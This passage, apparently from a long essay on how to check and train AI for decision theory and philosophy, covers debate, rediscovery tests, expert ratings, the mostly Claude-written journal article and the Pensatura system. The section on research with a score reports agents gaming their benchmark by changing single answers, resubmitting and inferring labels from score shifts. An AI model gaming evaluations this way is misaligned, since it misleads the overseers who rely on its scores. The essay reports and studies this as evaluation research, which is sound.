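The paper's remedy is to have the opponent give each subclaim a probability, rather than requiring it to find the flaw. The first debater must then pick a probability that it claims is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim further. In the example, the opponent could give every step 99% and so doubt the conclusion without denying any particular step. The paper acknowledges that this method also has limitations.

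People who reject an argument can still disagree about which step is wrong, as many critics of Anselm's proof that God exists do. In decision theory, a word such as "can" or "if" may also change meaning partway through an argument, and that error is hard to trace to a single step.

Debate may be more useful for deciding whether an objection succeeds than for deciding which theory is right. Researchers could test this with the 52 critiques that Cooper and colleagues' raters discussed at length. Models would debate each critique before a new judge, and researchers would check whether the judge's rating moved toward the experts' consensus.

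### Rediscovery

Researchers can also test whether a model can reach an advance that people have already made. In decision theory, UDT would be a natural choice. The test would need a model trained only on texts from before March 2009, when Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging. Researchers would describe that problem and others like it, ask for a theory that handles them, and compare the result with Dai's. The 2010 correction would make a good second test. Researchers would give the model Dai's original version and see whether it finds the case where copies with different inputs fail to coordinate, and whether it can repair the theory.

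Nobody seems to have published such a test for decision theory. Unlike the other checks, it would measure the ability to produce a new formalism rather than judge one, but it would be hard to run well. Today's models were trained on text about UDT, so they can't be tested this way. Much of their training text was written after 2009, so a model trained without it would probably be weaker. Later training could also reintroduce newer ideas if the people or models grading the answers know them.

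The score would also be hard to interpret. Parts of UDT already existed in 2009. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that David Gauthier had argued in 1989 for evaluating plans instead of single decisions in Newcomb-like problems, and that Gary Drescher had proposed something similar in 2006. A model that suggested choosing a policy might only be repeating them. A test that looked for resemblance to UDT would also fail a model that found a different theory as good as Dai's or better. And if a model proposed a hundred theories, one of which resembled UDT, picking it out would take hindsight. A fair test should therefore make the model choose its best proposal before anyone compares it with UDT.

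It would be easier to use an advance published after a current model's training ended. Andrews and Sarkar took this precaution with stock forecasts, using only dates after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, so that it could not have learned the outcomes. A researcher could similarly give a model the bargaining problem that safe Pareto improvements address, provided that the idea was not in its training data, and see whether it proposes them. Little time passes between the end of a model's training and its release, so few advances would qualify, and most would be smaller than UDT.

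Even a clear success would show only that the model can reach ideas that people came to value, not that those ideas are correct.

### Expert assessment and later use

Expert judgment is the most direct check on an argument, and it can be precise. One argument in Cooper and colleagues' dataset has two premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique that Claude Opus 4 overrated attacks the first premise. Another critique attacks the second, arguing that it already contains a moral claim because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. Three experts gave the critique of the second premise overall ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1, and gave the critique of the first almost no credit. The two critiques sound very similar, and a check for consistency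 or exploitability would not distinguish them.

Discussion improves the assessment by bringing out points that one rater missed. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the critique, and either may add a revised rating with a note explaining the change. The original rating stays on record, so others can see how much the discussion changed it. Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest model judges. This can catch an expert's oversights, but it may also shift the answer key toward the ratings of the models that researchers later score against it.

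Raters do not see who wrote a critique, but they can often tell when a model did. This could bias their ratings if they judge models' work more harshly, or if they expect it to be careless and stop reading early. Experts who share a background can also share a mistake, so when they assess an argument about causal decision theory, agreement between committed causal and evidential theorists would be stronger evidence than agreement within either group.

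Good ideas tend to help people with later problems, so another check is to see whether a contribution is still useful years later. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Harper discussed a case called Death in Damascus, in which a man must choose between two cities and Death is waiting in the one that Death predicted he would choose. The sale of the two boxes has a similar structure, so the case was still helping people produce new arguments more than forty years later. Dai's idea of choosing a policy has also been useful in later work, since FDT and the revised version of CDT both use something like it.

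Later use of a concept can show that it is valuable before anyone agrees on how to define its value. But this check takes years, and people can build on an idea because it is convenient or fashionable. Updateless decision theory has led to many new puzzles, which may mean either that it uncovered real problems or that it started from a mistake. Later use will also become weaker evidence if models write much of the later work, because they may share biases toward certain ideas.

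### Matching the checks to the contributions

Consistency and rediscovery tests mostly help to decide how much to trust a model before looking at its work. The table shows which checks help most for assessing a particular contribution.

| Contribution | Most useful checks | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a known result | Reading the source | Whether the result applies to the problem at hand |
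| Proving or refuting a stated claim | Proof checking, and a person's reading of the formal statement | Whether to accept the assumptions |
| Producing an objection | Calculating the theory's verdict; expert assessment; perhaps debate | Whether the verdict is unacceptable, if intuitions differ |
| Proposing a new formalism | Proof checking for contradictions; a search for offers that exploit it; later use | Whether it captures rational choice |
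| Giving good reason to change one's view of which theory is right | Assessment by experts from opposing sides, after discussion | Whether the experts share a mistake |

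## Whether skill at philosophy can be trained without an answer key

The methods for judging conceptual work either take up experts' time or cover only part of the work. This makes them hard to use in training, where a company has to grade a model's answers many thousands of times. Some people expect models to become good philosophers anyway, as a by-product of becoming good at everything else. Others think models could surpass people in mathematics and science and still do philosophy badly, perhaps without anyone noticing.

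### Why checkable work improves fastest

Reinforcement learning, the method that made Kimi favor CDT, makes a model's higher-graded answers more likely. Even that small experiment needed 35,840 grades (16 answers to each of 32 prompts at each of 70 steps). A program could calculate them from the payoffs almost instantly, but an expert grading that many philosophical critiques, at a plausible ten minutes each, would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

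A judge's mistakes matter most when good answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. If the proof checker Lean grades the attempts, every one that passes is a real solution. A less reliable judge might pass every real solution but also 5% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 solutions and 495 failures would then pass, so about five-sixths of the answers that training reinforces would be wrong. Training may still help, because solutions pass twenty times as often as failures, but the model also learns whatever made the 495 failures look good to the judge.

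Answers in mathematics and programming can be graded easily and accurately, so one would expect faster progress there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is harder to train, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. There may be no way to grade a definition of logical counterfactuals, even after a long wait. The difficulty of grading such work may be why extended "thinking" improved models' judgment of arguments so little in 2025.

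### Research with and without a score

Anthropic has shown how well AI agents can do research when there is a score to raise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker model that makes many mistakes. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than the weaker model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

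The agents had the advantage of 800 hours of combined work, and they did better when the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore. One of their best ideas brought no clear gain when Wen and colleagues tried it in Anthropic's production training. Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as changing a single answer, resubmitting, and inferring the correct label from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tests difficult to game.

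*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no such score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data in tables has shifted away from what a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original paper reviewed the result. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

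The agents did almost all of the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. They did much worse at deciding what to do next. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap." When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the flawed design, much as models in the counterexample game kept patching definitions they should have rethought.

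The score may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Wen and colleagues' agents only had to beat a week of tuning, while the other agents were compared with research that had taken months. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two. In their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate AI research, and that this could influence their work. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but both models are now several releases old.

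Newer evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, which they describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is the task closest to decision theory.

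*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three authors worked on the study of the two papers, so their view is not independent support for its findings. That study was also done only once, so it cannot show that the gap is growing. Conceptual-reasoning scores have risen steadily since late 2024, so models are clearly improving on at least some work without an answer key. The gap could still widen if they improve faster at mathematics. Those scores also mostly reflect how well models judge arguments, whereas the agents struggled mainly to produce research.

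### Being able to do philosophy and actually doing it

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, is fairly confident that models will eventually be able to do good philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he separates this capability from the disposition to use it. A model has the capability if it can do the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it does that sort rather than some other kind.

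Carlsmith says that philosophers, among other things, work out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, test this on strange examples, and then adjust the definition or give up an intuition until the two fit. Similarly, the concept of a rational choice is usually easy to apply but becomes difficult in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend some concepts, especially in ethics, but that people may still care a great deal which way an AI extends them, so he writes "human-like" philosophy instead of "correct" philosophy.

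Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict how a person would respond to any wording of a question. It can't find out which kinds of influence are acceptable by asking the person, because it knows the answer will depend on the wording it chooses. It has to apply the concept of manipulation itself, in situations that people have never faced. Carlsmith also mentions decision theory, since AIs that approached it wrongly could do catastrophic damage in conflicts and negotiations. The Kimi experiment is a small example of training that changed a model's disposition without removing its capability, because Kimi could still apply the theories afterward but reached different verdicts.

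Carlsmith argues that AIs will become capable at philosophy by default, because AIs that are better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too. The reason he gives is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the systems companies build will be better at everything. In a reply to Carlsmith, Wei Dai, who devised UDT, asks what happens if AIs become more competent than people in most areas but lag behind in philosophy.

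Decision theory also poses a problem for judging answers by what people would endorse on reflection. One-boxers and two-boxers have reflected for decades and still endorse different answers. Carlsmith expects such differences and compares them to the question of whose values an AI should serve. That comparison works well if people want different things, but a two-boxer usually thinks one-boxing is a mistake, and would not be satisfied by an AI that reasons like a two-boxer for two-boxers and like a one-boxer for everyone else.

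### Whether skill carries over from fields with answers

In a guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophical skill could come from general intelligence. The blogger gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if people could not, the blogger thinks AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than people do.

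The central argument is an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected for intelligence because it helped our ancestors reproduce, and philosophical ability came with it, even though solving Newcomb's problem did not help them have more children. People now know things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. Companies will probably train AIs to think clearly more directly than evolution selected for clear thinking in people, so Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become better at philosophy than people.

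Two other considerations support the same conclusion. Philosophy mostly doesn't need physical experiments, so AIs could make progress quickly. An enormous amount of AI labor will also be available to invent better ways to train philosophers. But fast reasoning can also reach wrong answers quickly, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that inventing a good training method might already require the ability to answer unverifiable questions.

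The analogy with evolution shows that philosophical knowledge can arise without anyone selecting for it, but evolution also produced the philosophers who still disagree about Newcomb's problem. The analogy is therefore a better reason to expect models to match good philosophers than to settle questions that good philosophers could not. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, in which case an AI with bad starting points would still be wrong.

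Carl Shulman has proposed choosing an AI to do philosophy based on its skill in fields where answers can be checked. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different approaches to forming beliefs. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general principles. The developers would test them all on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the one that did best. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but worries that the methods that work best in those fields might not work best where answers can't be checked.

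Newcomb's problem shows how the plan could fail. A causal theorist and an evidential theorist can agree on every theorem and every forecast and disagree only about which probabilities should guide a choice, so no forecasting contest would separate them. Developers could instead measure each AI's winnings in games with a good predictor, which are easy to verify. The one-boxing AIs would win, but Lewis would have replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. Developers who chose this test would therefore already be taking a side in the dispute.

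There is little evidence yet on how far skill carries over. Generally capable models tend to judge arguments better, but not always. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggests that AIs trained mostly on games and code might learn to do well in fields where data is hard to collect. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers who see a growing chasm, agrees that this is what people should watch for.

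### Surpassing the philosophers a model learns from

Another approach is to train models on examples of excellent philosophy. Carlsmith recommends this, and would especially like examples of people applying a concept to a new case they actually face, rather than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. Models are already trained on a great deal of philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers below those of PhD students but above those of most undergraduates.

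Published work may leave out what a model most needs to learn. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that AI's abilities are uneven because some mental functions shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone. These include monitoring one's own thinking, switching flexibly between approaches, and reasoning from evidence to the best explanation. The agents that settled too early on a research design were weak in much the same areas. A paper on decision theory presents the formalism its authors kept, and rarely describes the ones they abandoned or how they knew when to give up. If Mineault and colleagues are right, training on more of these papers would improve a model's philosophical writing sooner than its reasoning. Records of failed attempts might help, and Wen and colleagues point out that AI agents produce these automatically.

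To surpass the examples it was trained on, a model also needs feedback on new work. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade a first generation of models. Training on those grades would produce models slightly better than the philosophers, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan requires judges who can recognize work better than their own. This seems plausible, since far more people can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than could write what he wrote.

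The study of the two papers offers some support for this. The agents' built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft of either paper, and AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But one of the outside AI reviewers that the agents consulted recommended accepting early drafts. And as Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well as the built-in one. The models' success at ranking critiques is better evidence. It also suggests that a generous judge need not be a problem, since training can favor the better answers as long as they get higher grades.

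After the first rung, the ladder relies on the judgment of models that people find increasingly hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers on which they converge. But models that learned from the same texts might converge whether or not the answers are right. The same problem arises when counting models' votes for one-boxing. The ladders might also never converge. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, and the same could be true of an ideal causal theorist and an ideal evidential one.

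### Training on approval

Dai's doubts are more basic, because he thinks nobody has a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be. People can explain fairly well why experiments help scientists find the truth, but they have no comparable explanation of why philosophical argument works when it does, so Dai is suspicious of assuming that the same training methods will suit both. Developers cannot state explicitly what skill they want, and they may not notice when a model lacks it. In his reply to Carlsmith, Dai warns that a model could seem philosophically competent and still lack important parts of how people do philosophy.

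He fears that by the time anyone discovers this, it will be too late to stop, a concern he also discussed in an interview with Forethought. The one narrow way out he sees is for the AIs to realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications. He expects them to lack this insight by default too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to instill than philosophical competence.

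Dai may be asking for more than training requires. Philosophers teach students without an agreed definition of philosophy, and Cooper and colleagues' raters came to agree on most critiques without a theory of what makes an argument good. People can evidently recognize a lot of good philosophy without being able to define it. It is less clear whether they could still recognize it in the work of a model trained intensively to win their approval. Dai thinks human evaluation is not safe under that much optimization pressure.

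Suppose a judge's rating of an answer is the sum of the answer's quality and its persuasiveness, and that across a model's answers the two vary independently, following bell curves of equal width. If the highest-rated answer beats the average by 10 points, we should expect 5 of them to come from persuasiveness. If the curve for persuasiveness is twice as wide as the one for quality, we should expect 8. In that case, training that favors highly rated answers will mostly make the model more persuasive.

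A bias toward fluent writing, which Qwen 3.6-27B may have had, changes which answers win, whereas scoring every answer generously does not. Wen and colleagues could detect their agents' tricks because they had correct labels to compare with, but Newcomb's problem has no such labels. Carlsmith points out that even if philosophers reached a consensus, they might still be wrong.

Models do not always chase approval. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to game the task. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. But the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers. Unlike Wen and colleagues' agents, they also had no score that they could raise by trial and error.

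Carlsmith hopes that researchers can use AI assistance to improve human judgment, and can examine how a model reaches its conclusions as well as the conclusions. Dai finds the published results of AI-assisted oversight underwhelming so far, and expects philosophy to be especially difficult. Developers could at least measure the problem by training a model to win approval for arguments that contain a planted error and seeing how far the ratings rise, since any rise would have to come from something other than soundness.

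Developers would also have to decide whose approval to use. Dai writes that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree, and that he sees no acceptable way to choose between traditions. In Newcomb's problem, most decision theorists in philosophy departments favor taking two boxes, while most LessWrong users favor taking one. A model trained on either group's approval would probably learn to give that group's answer. Bentham's Bulldog wants judges to grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. This should reduce the effect but would not remove it, because the theory judges already hold often affects which thought experiments they find compelling.

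## What happened when researchers used models for agent foundations and philosophy

Researchers already use models for conceptual work, although nobody has settled how to train them for it. So far this has produced a lot of useful searching, some proofs, and at least one article in a well-known philosophy journal. "An AI wrote this paper" can describe very different divisions of labor, so it matters in each case who supplied the problem, the main idea, the argument and the prose, and who checked the result.

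### Agent foundations

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical accounts of agency, including decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its topics include logical counterfactuals and updatelessness. In a 2026 online discussion, a researcher described how language models had performed in joint work with a colleague. The colleague tried to delegate something to a model at least once a day on average.

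The models were most useful as a better search engine. They could often find a fact the pair needed if somebody had already established it, and occasionally they could combine a few such facts to complete a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. The researcher called the models "almost always useless" for anything novel, because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

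In this work, people supplied the problems and ideas and checked the models' work. The models found references to known results and, less often, proved claims they were given.

Those two contributions leave out a lot, as the example of FairBot shows. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Once somebody had defined FairBot and asked whether two FairBots cooperate, a model that knew Löb's theorem could plausibly prove that they do. But most of the originality was in thinking of FairBot. Similarly, the AI system that reproved results about such programs in Lean proved no new theorems, because people had already chosen the programs and proved the outcomes. When Dickens let Claude choose the assumptions for its proofs about ethics, its choices were the disappointing part.

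Someone later asked whether two newer models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, had changed this, adding that they had seen no significant difference but had become lazy about testing. One reply said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had dramatically sped up the pair's coding even before Fable. It wrote simple experiments well and mostly tested what they had asked for, but its taste was mediocre, and they would not have let it write research code unsupervised. Apart from coding, models still served mainly as a search engine. Another reply said that it was too early to judge the two new models, but that they were definitely better at what earlier models had already done fairly well.

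These reports are a few people's impressions and don't include a count of attempts, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the reports are hard to reconcile with the results in mathematics. In October, an internal OpenAI model fully solved about 6% of the open problems it attempted. If the pair had made one request a day with the same chance of success, the probability of at least one solution in 20 working days would have been 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%.

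Part of the explanation must be that OpenAI's model was stronger and had hours of computation for each problem. But the problems on OpenAI's list also had exact statements, whereas in agent foundations finding the right statement can be most of the work. Researchers could test which explanation matters more by giving the best current models questions that people in the field have already formalized. If the models solved about as many as they do in mathematics, formalization would be the bottleneck.

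Asking a model for novel ideas might be useful even if nearly all of them are bad. Suppose that one idea in 200 is good and that a researcher needs five minutes to reject a bad one. Finding each good idea then takes about 17 hours. If a second model ranks the ideas, and the top tenth of its ranking contains half of the good ones, one idea in 40 in that tenth is good, and finding each takes a little over three hours. Models are better at ranking objections than at deciding whether one succeeds, so this is a sensible way to use them. It is unclear whether they can rank new formalisms equally well, and a researcher who has just read 39 worthless proposals may not consider the fortieth carefully.

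### An article written mostly by Claude

Academic philosophy has a better-documented case. In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Its listed author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor who writes with a PhD student. They divided the work as follows:

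| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Thesis and focus | Goldstein |
| Arguments | Mostly Claude, though Goldstein developed some |
| Prose | Mostly Claude, with some editing by Goldstein |
| Checking | Goldstein corrected some errors and approved the drafts |

The article's closing acknowledgments mention Claude. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), adds that Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude had worked. The journal's editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explained in an email that Claude could not be a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems as authors.

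Defending a thesis means trying to give readers good reason to change their view, which is the most ambitious of the five kinds of contribution. Here a person chose the thesis and a model wrote most of the argument. The case therefore shows that a current model can produce publishable philosophical argument under an expert's supervision, but not that it can find a thesis worth defending or notice by itself when a draft has gone wrong.

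Publication is also weaker evidence of quality than usual. Brennan described publishing the article as an experiment, and *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that the journal knowingly published it to spark debate about the nature of scholarship. The editors therefore had a reason to publish it that they would not have had for an ordinary submission of equal quality.

The reaction from other philosophers does not settle the matter. Goldstein's post had drawn more than 340 comments by late September, but Svensson reports that the discussion quickly turned to what philosophy is for. Many critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsily written, which she says is a long-standing problem in philosophy. A more informative test would be to give the same thesis to Claude and several doctoral students, with the same supervisor and amount of supervision, and ask philosophers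 to rate the resulting arguments without knowing who wrote them.

Goldstein says his aim is to discover new and important truths, and that good use of AI increases the number people discover. The most useful evidence for this would be a list of the points in the article that he would not have thought of himself. A supervisor who corrects the arguments and edits the prose may benefit by saving time, but without learning anything new.

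Later in August the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes Seth Lazar, an associate editor at the journal. Lazar says that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. This reason applies equally to an excellent article by an AI, so the ban is not a judgment of the quality of Claude's work. Other journals have also become stricter. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026) calls its new policy precautionary and tells referees never to use AI to formulate a report.

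Bans like this may make it harder to learn what models can do. Goldstein had little reason to hide Claude's role, but an author who now submits a similar article to the same journal has to hide a model's role or be rejected. Most of the AI-written arguments that such journals publish will then be undeclared.

### Undeclared use and unsuccessful papers

Many philosophers already use AI in work they publish. Maximilian Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht University, estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, and the share is rising, according to Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026).

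The figure depends on which detection software he uses and how many false positives he allows. For example, if a detector flags 12% of articles and catches 80% of those that contain AI-generated text, the true share of articles with such text is about 14% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, and about 9% if it wrongly flags 5%.

Even an exact figure would measure AI use only in the prose, which matters least here. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of how often models supply ideas. One philosopher may have had a model polish the English of their own argument, while another may have taken an objection from a model and written it up without help, which no detector would catch. Loi argues in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (Loi, 2025) for tracking AI assistance openly. Such a record could separate the two uses if it noted where each argument came from.

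Published articles also show only the successful attempts. *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier, 2026) reports that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, and *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) describes some journals as flooded. In a statement included in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), Lazar says that AI systems can now produce a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper in one shot.

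Nobody has published both the number of AI-written submissions and the number that journals accepted, so there is no success rate to compare with the 6% in mathematics. Goldstein's article would be a poor guide to that rate, because Goldstein is an expert who chose the thesis and corrected errors, while the AI-written submissions presumably include many that nobody competent had read closely.

A contest could provide better evidence, because its organizers know how many entries they received. Weinberg mentions one, the AI Philosophy Competition, among the efforts to test whether AIs can produce philosophical research. Its deadline was in October, and its results are due in January 2027. A strong winning entry would show what the best system and the most persistent entrant can produce together, while the weaker entries would better indicate what a philosopher should expect from an ordinary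 attempt. Both would be much easier to interpret if entrants recorded how many drafts they discarded, since a person who picks the best of 50 papers has contributed a good deal of judgment even without writing any of them.

### Philosophers' changing standards

The people who assess AI's philosophy may also change their standards as they get used to it. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The scholars assessed anonymized answers to philosophical questions, rated their own familiarity with generative AI and its philosophical abilities, and gave interviews about how their attitudes had changed. As they became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking.

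One could read this as an unfair change of standard. If a scholar thinks in the first year that good philosophy means stating a position clearly and answering objections, then changes that definition in the third year because models can now do both, the scholar's low opinion of models is not a response to their work.

But the scholars may instead have learned, with good reason, to give less weight to polish. In people, fluent writing and good reasoning tend to go together, so someone who has read only human philosophy has seldom needed to separate them. Models' critiques tend to be fluent whether or not they are good, as a reader learns after seeing many polished but empty arguments.

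Researchers could test the two explanations by asking scholars to rate a fixed set of answers at the start and again three years later, without telling them who wrote each one. If the scholars had only become more hostile to AI, their ratings of answers they believed to be human should stay the same. If they had learned not to be swayed by fluent prose, they should also give lower ratings to polished but empty answers by people, and their ratings should move closer to those that experts reach after long discussion. Meng and colleagues' study had only 16 participants, too few to show how common the change is among philosophers.

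The change in standards is a reason for decision theorists to write down what would count as a contribution before they look at a model's work. For example, a researcher could specify that a useful objection to UDT must describe a case in full, derive UDT's verdict correctly, and seem like a problem to at least one person who accepts the theory. That would make it harder to dismiss a good objection because a model wrote it, or to accept a bad one because it reads well.

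### Pensatura

Goldstein used a general-purpose model and kept track of the argument himself, whereas Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a system, Pensatura, that does this for the user. Loi notes that Clay and Ontiveros argued in 2021 that AI could give philosophers "a suite of tools." Such tools might map arguments, survey the literature or check consistency, and Loi distinguishes them from the general-purpose models that scholars now use as writing aids.

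*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) explains how Pensatura works. When a user asks a philosophical question, the system coordinates AI tasks that look into sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an answer. It keeps this work so that later inquiries can use, challenge or extend it. For each argument, the system records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections.

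Nozick's argument for two-boxing shows what this separation could achieve. One could record it with three premises:

- In the case of the two possible fathers, it is rational to choose graduate school, even though that choice is bad news about the disease.
- In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is likewise bad news about something the choice cannot affect.
- The two cases do not differ in any other way that matters.

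The conclusion is that taking both boxes is rational. The support claim is that if an act is rational in one case, and a second case is the same in every way that matters, the corresponding act is rational there too. Few people would object to that. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the third premise because they think a good predictor differs from a gene in a way that matters. In an ordinary essay, a reader has to work out which part of the argument this objection attacks. A record like Pensatura's would attach the objection to that premise, where someone later asking about a prisoner's dilemma between copies could find it.

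Pensatura treats an argument's premises jointly, which matters when it also assigns probabilities. Suppose someone gives Nozick's premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and considers them independent. Each premise is more likely than not, but the probability that all three are true is only about 0.49. The conclusion could still be likely, since there are other arguments for two-boxing, but this argument would support it less than a quick look at the premises suggests.

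Clay and Ontiveros report a working prototype that includes tools for handling such probabilities and uses Lean to check formalized arguments. In the example, Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises and the support claim, but it could not help assess the third premise, which is the one in dispute.

The record also separates what an author argued from later improvements, and keeps rival readings of a text. This should help with silent repairs, since the record would mark any steps a model had added to Nozick's argument. It could also keep both formal versions of Anselm's premise about nonexistence.

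A record that grows automatically can also accumulate mistakes. If Pensatura's models accepted objections as readily as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the counterexample game, many bad ones would enter the record, and later inquiries would build on them. These mistakes should at least be easier to repair than they were in the game, because the record's structure should let a person who rejects an objection trace which conclusions relied on it.

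In terms of the five kinds of contribution, Pensatura is designed to find existing arguments, produce objections, and combine them into reasons for accepting an answer. The user supplies the question and models do most of the rest. The prototype covers only philosophical questions about AI research, but Clay and Ontiveros intend to extend it. They want to provide "philosophy on demand" to people making important decisions. This will be easier where philosophers already broadly agree but decision-makers don't know their work. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, so a quick answer would have to take a side, and the most useful part of the response might be the list of premises on which the sides differ.

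### What more computation could buy

Strohmaier expects philosophy to become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant portion of research. A department's output would then depend partly on how much computation it could afford, as is already true in much of science. The attempts so far suggest that money buys some kinds of work much more reliably than others. OpenAI's October proofs cost at most very roughly $1,000 each, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not produce an acceptable paper with $3,000 of model use per paper.

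A commenter on Kaufman (2026), *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, describes a kind of philosophical work that may fall between these two. Kaufman argues that philosophers will never build up a body of agreed truths. The commenter replies that they still accumulate results about which theories face which objections, and calls much of this work "combinatorial mapping." A philosopher takes a theory, tries objections until one works, then varies the theory and starts again. The commenter expects AI to become superhuman at this because the main obstacle is the number of combinations.

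The counterexample game, in which definitions grew longer but no better, is a reason for caution about this idea. But in decision theory, models are good at one part of the task, working out what a theory recommends in a given case. A researcher could ask a model to apply 20 versions of the theories to 200 problems, producing 4,000 verdicts that would take a person about 667 hours at ten minutes each. A model that was right 98% of the time, as Claude Fable 5 was on DTBench's undisputed questions, would make about 80 mistakes, and comparing two independent attempts would catch many of them.

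Most of the 4,000 verdicts would be uninteresting. The valuable ones would be those where two theories that people had thought equivalent give different answers. DTBench's developers have struggled to find such cases for FDT and an updateless version of EDT. A model could propose thousands of candidates and discard those where both theories clearly give the same answer. In some of the remaining cases, FDT's answer would depend on what counts as the same decision procedure, and the model would have to flag those cases instead of choosing a definition and calculating from it.

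## What human judgment is still needed for

In both agent foundations and philosophy, people still do most of the work that takes judgment, though models may take over some of it as they improve. Counterfactual mugging helps show which parts. UDT advises the agent to pay $100 after the coin lands heads, because agents who pay would have won $10,000 on tails. But by then, paying can no longer help. Suppose a researcher with a very capable model must decide whether to accept this advice. The model can do the arithmetic, find the literature and write arguments on both sides, but five tasks remain for the researcher.

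| Task | The question in this example |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Is it worth finding out whether one should pay? |
| Checking a definition | Does the formal version of UDT express what its supporters mean? |
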